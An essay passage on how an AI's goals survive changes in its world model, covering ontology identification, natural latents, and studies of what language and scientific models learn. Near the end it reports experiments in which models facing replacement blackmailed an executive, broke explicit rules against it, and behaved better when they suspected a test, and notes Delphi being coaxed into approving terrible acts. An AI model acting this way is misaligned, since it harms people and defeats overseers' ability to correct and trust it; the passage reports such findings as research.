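So far, one name has covered a corridor that grew by a square, carbon atoms with parts, and the death of God. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that these need different treatment. His thesis at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, separates changes in how finely a model describes the world from changes in context:

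| Kind | Example | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | heat as the motion of molecules | a law that links the old term to the new one |
| Multiple realisability | pain in brains that differ | evidence from behaviour, and usually some theory |
| Incommensurability | mass in Newton's theory and in Einstein's | an understanding of both theories |
| Environmental context | a larger world than the agent supposed | a test of whether the change helps or hinders the goal |
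| Social context | a new use of the word "person" | attention to how people speak and act |

To illustrate environmental context, Pärnpuu puts de Blanc's agent in the second row of a square grid, four squares wide, and then lengthens the first row to five. This makes the agent's goal of reaching "the right end" ambiguous, even though its own row hasn't changed. The agent can only move left and right within its row, so it can still reach the end of that row but not the rightmost edge of the world.

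His other example of this kind is less convincing. An agent that drives people to work learns astrophysics, and Pärnpuu fears that it will stop driving them because one car journey makes no difference on a cosmic scale. But dividing every utility by a trillion doesn't change which action has the highest utility. The agent would abandon its passengers only if the larger world also contained something more valuable for it to do.

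He considers incommensurability the hardest kind. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he says that Einstein's theory replaced Newton's concepts instead of explaining them, so no law connects the two. Even if that is true of the concepts, it may matter little to most goals. A machine told to deliver a tonne of flour can easily switch from one theory to the other, because at the speed of a lorry their predictions differ by only a few parts in a thousand trillion. Whether a goal survives seems to depend less on how different the theories are than on whether they disagree about the situations the machine will act in.

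Pärnpuu treats some goals separately because they were faulty to begin with. Suppose medieval engineers had believed that witches cause disease, and had built a machine to reduce disease by eradicating witches. Better medicine would show that killing the accused had no effect on disease, but it would include nothing that "witch" could refer to. The engineers would want the machine to stop pursuing witches and keep trying to reduce disease. It could do this only if they had told it that eradicating witches was a means to reducing disease.

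The failures also differ in how dangerous they are. Pärnpuu reproduces a list by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who sees no danger in an agent that can no longer make sense of the world. The worst case on his list is an agent whose goal has picked up a lot of random error, because the people in charge would struggle to detect the change. By this standard, Dai's robot failed in the least dangerous way, since its owner would notice that it had stopped. If it had started collecting washers instead, he might not have noticed for months.

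### Whether carbon-14 counts

The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) argues that most standard examples have fairly obvious answers. Nearly everyone would tell the machine to count nuclei with six protons. Yudkowsky agrees that rebinding gets harder in edge cases. A carbon-14 atom forms the same chemical bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. Before the machine knew about neutrons, the question of whether carbon-14 counted as carbon for its purposes could not arise. Now the machine has to choose, and Arbital says that the choice is itself a value judgement.

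Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Someone who wanted diamonds for a ring might not mind, but someone who wanted them to last forever would. Chemists classify carbon-14 as carbon because it has six protons, and the number of protons largely determines how an atom bonds. The machine can't determine from that classification whether its goal was about bonding or permanence.

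Yudkowsky sees the same structure in the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People used to apply "person" to whole human beings. Now they know that minds depend on many parts and abilities, and that chimpanzees have some of these, such as empathy and planning, but have a smaller frontal cortex and no language with human grammar. Even if everyone agreed on the anatomy, anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions would have to choose which regions were enough, and that choice would be a moral judgment about how much chimpanzees matter.

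The AI researcher known as davidad suggests one reason to think such a question has a right answer. He does so in a 2026 *Dialogue* on whether there is a natural abstraction of good, meaning a category that any sufficiently capable learner would arrive at. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it is to be good. If he is right, there may be a fact about chimpanzees that a better learner could discover. But the models' agreement with one another would be weak evidence for this, because they learned from much the same human writing.

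In reply to Dai, another reader argued that the problem has too many solutions. Countless translations will agree with our old values in familiar cases but disagree with one another about the rest. This seems to describe the carbon-14 case better than either davidad's view or Dai's worry that there may be no solution. If the machine's builders never thought about isotopes and had no further purpose that would settle the matter, then nothing they wanted favours one answer. With chimpanzees, people do have further purposes and beliefs to consult, above all about suffering, and these may rule out many answers without leaving exactly one.

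A machine that can't tell whether something counts as a diamond could sort cases into clear diamonds, clear non-diamonds and unclear ones, and make only clear diamonds. It would lose very little by avoiding carbon-14, since only about one carbon atom in a trillion in living things is carbon-14. People could likewise avoid some unclear cases by not creating beings whose status they couldn't decide, but they may already be doing the opposite. Kulveit (2025), in *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology*, points out that an AI doesn't need to think of itself as a single, separate individual that has to fear its own end, but may come to do so because people model it on themselves. If they do this to a system that runs as thousands of copies, they will have to decide whether ending one copy is a death or no more than closing a window on a computer. It is too late to avoid the question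 of chimpanzees' status, because people already keep them in zoos and clear the forests they live in.

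## Temperature and the variables that two models must share

People who want a machine's help face a translation problem even if the machine never discovers new physics, because they state their wishes in terms of their own model of the world and the machine has a different one. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth named this problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He starts from the fact that people mostly care about latent variables, which are quantities they infer but never observe directly. For example, a person infers from the light reaching her eyes that there are trees, cars and other people who are happy or unhappy.

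Suppose a woman's brother went missing ten years ago. She wants him to be living happily somewhere, though she may never find out whether he is. A machine that forged cheerful letters from him would change her estimate of his happiness without affecting his happiness. Wentworth imagines a machine meant to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds to rank. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a remote country. People rank a world low when they notice a mass grave in a news photograph, but they usually notice no sign of the genocide, so the machine may infer that they want genocides kept out of the news.

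So the machine should aim at the things themselves and not at people's estimates of them. But someone may want ghosts to be happy. If the machine adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that her wish is about. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. Wentworth thinks some variables clearly do correspond to something, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree yields information about other trees.

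A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* notes that de Blanc had already described much the same difficulty for a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer suggests that a person has a loose outline of the world which many detailed theories could fill in. Each theory comes with a map back to the outline, where her values attach, so they apply whichever theory is true. This would explain how people could care about warmth both before and after they learned about molecules. But the outline can never change, so the suggestion doesn't help someone whose outline contains things that don't exist, such as ghosts.

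### What Bob's explanation has to contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for variables that another person's model can't avoid containing. Alice and Bob observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and explain them by different latent variables. Two conditions matter:

- **Mediation:** once we know the variable, the parts are independent, so learning about one tells us nothing more about the other.
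- **Redundancy:** we can work out the variable from either part alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Some versions of the theory require only that we can recover the variable when any one part is missing, which is equivalent when there are two parts. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example. Alice draws some green and purple lines at random and sends Bob a copy of the green ones, to which he adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent because we can see them in either picture, and once we know them, Alice's purple lines don't help us predict Bob's.

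The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of observations of the two parts. Being right equally often isn't enough, but they may disagree about everything else. The theorem also assumes that each has a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. Alice can then guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers also meets the redundancy condition.

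The "if" half has a short proof in the exact case. Call Alice's variable *A* and Bob's *B*. By redundancy, there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Given a value of *B*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent by mediation, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. If *A* could still take two values, there would be some chance that *f*₁ gave one and *f*₂ gave the other. But the two functions always agree, so *A* can take only one value for each value of *B*, which makes *A* a function of *B*.

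The "only if" half holds because Bob could choose *X*₁ itself as his latent variable. This choice meets the mediation condition, because someone who knows everything about the first part can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same reasoning, of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

### A coin tossed 1,000 times

A coin of unknown bias meets the first condition exactly, since each toss is independent of the others once we know the bias. A single toss reveals very little about the bias, so the second condition fails if we treat every toss as a separate part. It does better if the parts are the first 500 tosses and the last 500. When the chance of heads is *p*, the share of heads in 500 tosses estimates it with a standard error of

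√(*p*(1 − *p*)/500)

This is at most about 0.022, so either half nearly determines the bias. Wentworth and Lorell, whose example uses a die, recommend this kind of grouping because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

"Nearly" matters here, because the two halves will usually give slightly different estimates. We could replace the exact bias with a coarser variable on which they are more likely to agree, but then the halves share information that the coarser variable leaves out. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the errors are roughly as follows. (One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

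| Variable, calculated from the first half | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second half | Information the halves still share once we know it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether at least half the tosses were heads | 0.08 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the share of heads | 0.6 bits | 0.7 bits |
| The exact number of heads | 5.6 bits | 0 bits |

The middle column measures the failure of redundancy and the last column measures the failure of mediation. No row has two small errors. Tossing the coin more often wouldn't bring both errors close to zero, because better estimates only allow narrower bands. But the halves would share more information, so the same errors would be smaller relative to it.

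Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem tolerates small errors of this sort. In their example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. Low uncertainty in this sense does mean that one could usually name the right value, though *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves that question open. A standard result in information theory limits the error rate of the best guess to half the number of bits, or 6% here. But that is an average, so the translation could still fail nearly always in some rare kind of case.

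### Air in two corners of a room

Gas in a sealed container is a much better case than the coin. If still air has settled to one temperature throughout, we can work out that temperature from either of two small regions some distance apart. A cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 25 million molecules, and their speeds alone determine the temperature to within about a twentieth of a degree. For a cube a millimetre across, the error is one or two millionths of a degree. Collisions keep scrambling the molecules' motions, so once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing about the motions in one region from those in the other. The coin's trade-off returns only for temperature differences too small for anyone to feel.

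The example assumes that we know how much air the container holds and that the air has the same temperature throughout. If we didn't know the amount of air, we could also estimate its density from either region, and temperature alone would no longer account for everything the two regions share. In a room with a stove at one end, the two regions have different temperatures, and neither thermometer reading is a natural latent.

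Where the conditions hold, they explain why the concept of temperature outlived the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. A believer in caloric and a modern physicist can agree about what thermometers will show in two corners of a room. Since the temperature can be read from either corner, anything the physicist uses to explain the connection between the corners must determine the temperature. The believer could have checked the conditions with his own thermometers, long before anyone could describe the molecules. The conditions don't guarantee that caloric has a counterpart in the physicist's model. If the old and new models of de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent made the same predictions about two parts of its region, its goal would have a counterpart in the new model.

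The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, but not that anyone can find it or calculate it. If Bob's variable lists the speed of every molecule, the temperature has to be worked out from a very long list. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to represent natural latents more directly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts. This is reasonable for temperature, which saves a learner a lot of work, but they don't prove it. Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which *Condensation* introduces, has a similar aim to theirs and also starts from the efficient storage of information.

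### When the predictions differ

Exact agreement about predictions is a strong requirement, but similar predictions don't guarantee similar natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post on the theory, shows this with a channel that receives a million random bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's opinion a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

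Alice's and Bob's predictions are about 50 bits apart by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used, because that much evidence would convert either of them to the other's opinion. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common. Although the two latents differ by a million bits, each meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit according to the person who uses it.

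This rules out the general bound that the theory's inventors wanted. I doubt that it rules out much translation in practice, because Alice and Bob don't agree in any ordinary sense. Fifty bits is small only compared with a million, and a single message would almost certainly show which of them was right. One reader of the post adds that a little evidence should sometimes change people's concepts completely, as when one clever experiment decides between two theories of the brain. The reader also suggests that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses about the channel separate instead of deriving one variable from a blend of them.

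The post also proposes a repair, which is to construct the variables so that Alice's and Bob's still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits. A later addition proves a general bound for this construction, which gets looser as the number of parts increases.

The theorem is harder to apply to a machine that predicts much better than people do, which is often why people want one. The machine may pick up connections between two parts of the world that people miss, and the theorem doesn't apply to those parts. People could restrict the theorem to parts about which they and the machine already agree, such as the thermometers in two corners of a room, but it would then guarantee nothing for a wish about something people predict badly.

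### A foggy mirror and a failed proof

The redundancy condition also excludes some variables that seem natural. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives a different example about temperature. Whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples may both depend on the temperature. Once you know the temperature, neither helps you predict the other. If you look at the mirror first, the person's skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature. But you still don't know the temperature exactly, so temperature fails the condition.

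Such a variable is a "stochastic" natural latent, but the theorem about Alice and Bob requires a "deterministic" one, whose value can be determined from either part alone. A version of the paper that Wentworth and Lorell dated March 2025 used the stochastic kind and gave a weaker guarantee. In the bathroom, a deterministic variable might separate the temperatures at which the mirror fogs from those at which it doesn't. As another reader points out, this works only if goose pimples appear at about the same temperature as the fog.

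In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one with comparable error. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours on the proof, hoping to improve its bound, before they found a fatal flaw in one step, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, produced with the help of language models and checked by computer. The new bound allows the deterministic variable's errors to be up to 1,771 times those of the stochastic one, so an error of a hundredth of a bit could become nearly 18 bits. Numerical tests suggest the true factor is closer to 2.

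The flaw cast doubt on how often people could expect to find a deterministic variable, but it didn't affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes one from the start.

### Trees, red cars and ghosts

Many manifest categories probably meet the conditions well enough. We can learn what oaks are generally like from either of two large groups of oaks, and once we know that, the details of one group add little to our knowledge of the other. Similar reasoning applies to water, iron and sparrows. The theory fits best where a category covers many similar things or where one thing has many similar parts.

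*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* asks what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car, and proves a related theorem without saying how it would answer the question. Even for a single car, the natural latent is the reflectance of the paint rather than "red". The door and the bonnet have the same paint, with the same reflectance at every wavelength, so someone who knows only that the car is red can still learn about the bonnet's reflectance by measuring the door's.

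"Red" does meet the redundancy condition, because either panel reveals it. The proof that *A* is a function of *B* does not assume that *A* mediates between the panels, so any variable that fully explains the connection between them must determine whether the car is red. An alien's model would therefore contain this information, but mixed in with many other groupings of paints, and the alien would have to study human eyes to single out "red". Cruelty seems to be in the same position. Each of two years of a guard's conduct may reveal that he is cruel, but both years also reveal his accent, his habits and his handwriting, and someone has to specify which of these we mind.

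Some things that people care about leave evidence in only one place. Wentworth imagines paying for a plaque with our names on it to leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, we might never find out, and there need be no evidence of it anywhere else. This problem is limited, because a learner could work out what a plaque with a name on it is from thousands of examples on Earth, then apply the category to one that nobody can see. With pain, the category itself may be the problem, since ratings and the brain signature diverged under a placebo and so can't both reveal how much pain someone is in.

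Suppose a woman believes that a ghost in her house is restless on some nights and calm on others. On restless nights she hears it in both the attic and the cellar, and its mood fully explains why the noises occur together. An engineer expects exactly the same noises but explains them by the wind in the pipes. By the theorem, the ghost's mood is a function of the wind. If the woman asked a machine to keep the ghost calm, it could use this translation and insulate the pipes.

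She would have quiet nights, but she wanted the ghost to be at peace, and there was never a ghost. The theorem matches variables by what they allow people to predict, and by that standard the ghost's mood turned out to be wind, just as germs turned out to be bacilli. People accept that germs are bacilli because bacilli have everything they wanted from the idea of a germ. The machine would need information about what the woman wanted from the ghost to determine why she should reject the claim that its mood is wind.

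A correct translation also does not change the machine's goal. The machine's model might contain a variable that exactly matches what parents mean when they say a nursery is too cold. The machine would need that variable to predict when they will get up and turn on the heating, even if it had no tendency to turn it on for them.

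## What present-day learners take from human text and from physical data

Whether a machine's model contains a variable like "too cold for the baby" is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested trained systems for some everyday categories. A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of text. People mostly write in manifest terms, so language models probably pick up many of the categories people live by. Scientific models learn from physical data, such as the orbits of planets or the structures of molecules, which contain little information about what people care about.

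### What text teaches about a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of words such as "flower" and "justice" with those of four language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500, which have 4,442 words in common. People rated the words on 18 scales. Seven cover qualities such as how good or bad a thing is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how far people experience the thing through each sense, counting sensations inside the body as a sense, and five measure how far they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

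The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the words in the same order as people do and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Some of the figures below come from the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad it is | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How much in control the word makes people feel | 0.62 | 0.63 |
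| How easy it is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience by moving the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

A correlation of 0.58 might be good if people often disagree with each other, so the researchers also compared each model with individual people. On all seven scales that don't concern the senses or movement, they found no sign that GPT-4 agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true for four of the six senses but only two of the five parts of the body. The other three models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on every sense and every part of the body.

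GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people's ratings link to sight. OpenAI has published little about how else the two models differ, so the images may not fully explain the improvement.

The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced things through the senses, but the models kept answering that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much human beings experience them, so the study tested what the models could predict about human experience. Someone can know a good deal about an experience without having it. People who have been blind from birth, for example, represent colours in much the way sighted people do. The models may have done badly on feet and legs because people seldom write about using them, even when they mention going to the shop.

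More training can reduce the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites an experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings of the senses and movement substantially improved a model's other ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 21 newer models had to list properties of abstract things, as people had done in two earlier experiments. People mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' answers differed from people's consistently and by a wide margin, though other studies have found that language models can approximate people's ratings of feelings and sensations. The researchers also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore contain information that doesn't appear in its answers unless someone asks for it. For example, it might not mention humiliation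 when asked whether a plan is unjust, even if it would rate humiliation as closely connected with injustice.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did as well on the scale for how good or bad a thing is, the closest to an evaluation, as on any other in the table. This result is encouraging, but the measure is crude. A model could correctly rate both "toothache" and "treachery" as bad without being able to tell a doctor who has run out of anaesthetic from one who withholds it.

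It also matters whose text a model has learned from. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) describes how Nava Haghighi and her colleagues asked four chatbots, "What is a human?" Every definition treated a human being as a biological individual. Google's Bard described people as "interconnected beings" only when the researchers asked about non-Western philosophies. Sellars thought that to see someone as a person is to see her as a member of a community, so the chatbots' usual answer was closer to a biologist's. These chatbots are several generations old, but the result complicates the idea that human text is simply the manifest image written down, since models learn from textbooks as well as letters.

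### Fox, starfish, cat

Vision models learn from photographs, sometimes with captions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind study that gave people and models three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat choose the starfish. Most vision models chose the cat, apparently because they relied on the background and texture of the photographs. A model that can identify hundreds of makes of car may also fail to group a car with an aeroplane, though both are large metal vehicles.

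The researchers had millions of human judgements, but these covered only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained on so few pictures would memorise them and lose other skills. They therefore froze a good vision model, trained a small addition to it on the human judgements, and used the result to produce artificial judgements about a million new pictures. Then they trained other models on the artificial judgements.

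*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), the study's preprint, reports that on one set of pictures, the model that started out worst chose the same odd one out as people in 68.6% of cases after the training, a relative gain of about 93.5%. This implies that it started at about 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People agreed with one another in only about 62% of these cases.

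A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by learning the majority's answer, so a higher agreement rate doesn't make it more human than people are. Suppose 70% of people choose the starfish, 20% the cat and 10% the fox. Two people picked at random will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), but a model that always chooses the starfish will agree with a randomly picked person 70% of the time. Such a model would be a poor guide to what the other 30% saw in the pictures, although Lampinen and Greff report that the retrained models were less certain about the cases that people took longer to decide.

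The retrained models also got better at other tasks, such as learning a new category from a single picture. So the human groupings seem to carry information about the world that the models had been missing, rather than just reflect a local habit. Still, producing those groupings took human judgements, and like McDowell's outsider, the models did much better once they could learn from people as well as pictures.

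### Ellipses or forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learns from physical data would arrive at the scientific image by itself. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

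Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

If the model had learned something like Newton's theory, it should need only a few examples of forces to work out the rest. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions of the others were poor. Next they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best summarised its predictions. They did this for five groups of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

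*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. A much simpler method, given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, led the same program to Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues also used a corridor much like de Blanc's, with five squares and the moves left, right and stay. Their models learned from long lists of moves and, once trained, always suggested legal ones. To test whether the models kept track of the squares, the researchers labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, trained the models on a hundred examples, and checked whether they gave two routes to the same square the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the transformer scored 0.48. It scored 0.68 for telling different squares apart, and an older kind of network did better on both.

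The models were more likely to confuse squares that allow the same moves, which in this corridor are the three in the middle. A machine that confused those squares could still reach either end. But if its goal were to stand beside a socket on the third square, it would have trouble detecting when it had arrived. The training rewarded it for predicting moves, and the difference between the second and third squares hardly matters for that purpose.

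In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor, though all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. Newer models may well do better.

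*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the planetary model's failure to how it received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a separate symbol, so the model started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu's group used ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes.

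They then varied how many past positions the model could use. When it could use the last 100, its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough to estimate how a planet is moving, which, combined with the force, determines where it goes next, but they are a poor basis for drawing an ellipse. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the model did something simpler than discovering Newton's whole law.

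Sellars would have recognised the difference between the model that used ellipses and the one that used forces. An ellipse summarises positions that astronomers can observe, as the litmus rule summarises colours and tastes, but nobody observes the force that physicists postulate to explain the ellipse. Both models learned from the same orbits, and the ellipse model made *better* long-range predictions because small errors disturbed it less. So training a machine on physical data doesn't ensure that it will describe the world in the scientific image's terms, and a demand for accuracy may even push it away from those terms. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the force model would cope with very unfamiliar situations, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

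### Fifty-nine models of matter

If different scientific models came to represent matter in the same way, that would be some evidence that their categories don't depend on how anyone built them. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some had learned from the three-dimensional positions of atoms, others from strings of letters that encode molecules, and others from proteins. Each model represents a structure as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position on an internal map. The researchers checked whether structures that were close together on one model's map were also close together on another's.

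The models' maps were surprisingly similar, even when one model had learned from strings of letters and the other from atoms. The better a model was at predicting the energy of a material, the more its map resembled that of the best model. When general-purpose language models were given molecules as strings of letters, their maps resembled those of the atomic models about as closely as the specialised string models' maps did. A language model has presumably read a lot of chemistry, so the line between learning from text and learning from physical data isn't sharp.

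Models can also agree because they are missing the same things. Most of the atomic models had learned from solid materials. When the researchers gave them large molecules quite unlike those materials, nearly all the models performed badly, yet their internal representations contained almost the same information. Wentworth and Lorell's theory gives some reason to hope that good learners will share their variables, but shared variables alone don't show that the models have learned well.

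Neither Vafa's group nor Edamadaka's tested for manifest categories, for example by checking whether a model of materials groups together the things that look pink, or the things that are safe to drink. Vafa's group looked for forces, squares in a corridor and positions on a game board, while Edamadaka's compared models only with one another, not with the way people sort things. I suspect that a good model of materials would contain much of what determines how a substance absorbs light, but that there would be no reason for it to group the pink substances together, since that grouping depends on human eyes. Someone could test this by training a simple program to pick out pink substances from the model's internal representations and counting how many labelled examples it needed.

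### Judging an act and doing it

For a while, moral judgement was a task for specialised models. In 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. It handled some changes of circumstance well. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as fine, and killing one to please your child as wrong. It agreed with people on more than 90% of test cases. But members of the public soon found that they could get it to approve terrible acts by adding that everyone would be happy. Delphi was already out of date when the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

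General-purpose language models had replaced it, without needing a special collection of moral judgements. In a study that Danica Dillion and colleagues published in the same year, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The ratings show what people found persuasive, not who was right. Still, a system that gives sensible verdicts on new dilemmas has learned some pattern from a finite number of examples, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would have predicted.

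A model can learn which acts people condemn and still do them. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*. They put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the emails reveal that an executive will replace the model that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

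Models often wrote out their reasoning before acting, and in some cases they described blackmail as unethical and then recommended it anyway. A missing ethical category therefore can't explain what they did. In one test, an explicit instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, but the model still broke the rule in more than a third of trials.

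The scenario was contrived, and its designers had closed off most of the harmless alternatives, so the models may have been continuing a story in which the affair was obviously there to be used. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55%) than when it wrote that it was probably being tested (under 7%). This counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it thought the scenario was fiction.

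Francesca Gomez later repeated the scenario with ten models and gave them an outside channel for complaints that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39% of trials to about 1%. The models may have been reluctant to do wrong and taken the decent option once they had one, or the channel may simply have been an easier way to avoid replacement. The result fits both readings, and a person's behaviour in the same position would often be just as ambiguous.

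Later Claude models almost never resorted to blackmail in this kind of test, but they had also become better at noticing tests. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported that the model often remarked that it was being tested, and that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. A model could know what good behaviour requires and still behave well only when it suspects a test.

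### Saying "we shall"

A person can also break a rule she sincerely accepts, so these experiments don't show that the models' moral talk was empty. Philosophers who draw on Sellars and his follower Robert Brandom disagree about whether such talk is part of norm-governed discourse or only reproduces its form.

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars pointed out that nobody could learn a first language by obeying its rules, because she would need a language to understand them. He answered that adults who know the rules first train children to behave in the right patterns. The duty belongs at first to the trainer, as it does when we say that a dog ought to come when its owner calls. Only later can the child criticise her own speech and other people's by the same rules. This describes the training of a language model rather well. People reward some answers and discourage others,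 and the model's output comes to fit rules even if the model never used those rules to produce it.

Ryan Simonelli argues in favour of the models in "Sapience without Sentience". Brandom liked to contrast a person with a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it has no idea that red things are coloured or that nothing can be red and green all over. On Brandom's view, understanding "red" consists largely in knowing what follows from what, and Simonelli argues that a model could in principle learn this from text alone. Unlike the parrot, a text-only model can draw these inferences but can't pick out a red thing.

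In "Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need" (2024), Reto Gubelmann argues that a model need not connect each word to something in the world for its words to have meaning. But in another article of the same year, he argues that language models don't perform speech acts, because asserting or promising something is an action, actions require intentions, and only a self-sustaining organism has intentions. The last step is the weakest, since Sellars allowed that a Martian could be a person whatever it was made of, and on Sellars' account of thoughts it is hard to see why a mind would need a metabolism.

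Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn offer a better objection in "AI Assertion". They argue that assertion is a practice in which people hold one another responsible, so only those open to sanction can take part. A colleague who keeps getting things wrong loses our trust, and she has reason to care about that. A chatbot caught in a false statement will usually apologise, but it may tell the next person the same thing unless its developers have given it a memory or train it on the complaint.

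This objection depends on how companies currently build and run their models, and a model that kept a record of its commitments and acted on it would weaken it. Some models already do a little of this within one long conversation, where they can withdraw a claim when someone refutes it and stop relying on it. But in the blackmail experiments, with nobody there to object, some models stated the standard and abandoned it within a paragraph.

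For now, people tend to hold someone other than the model responsible for what it says. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, which contradicted the airline's policy. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.
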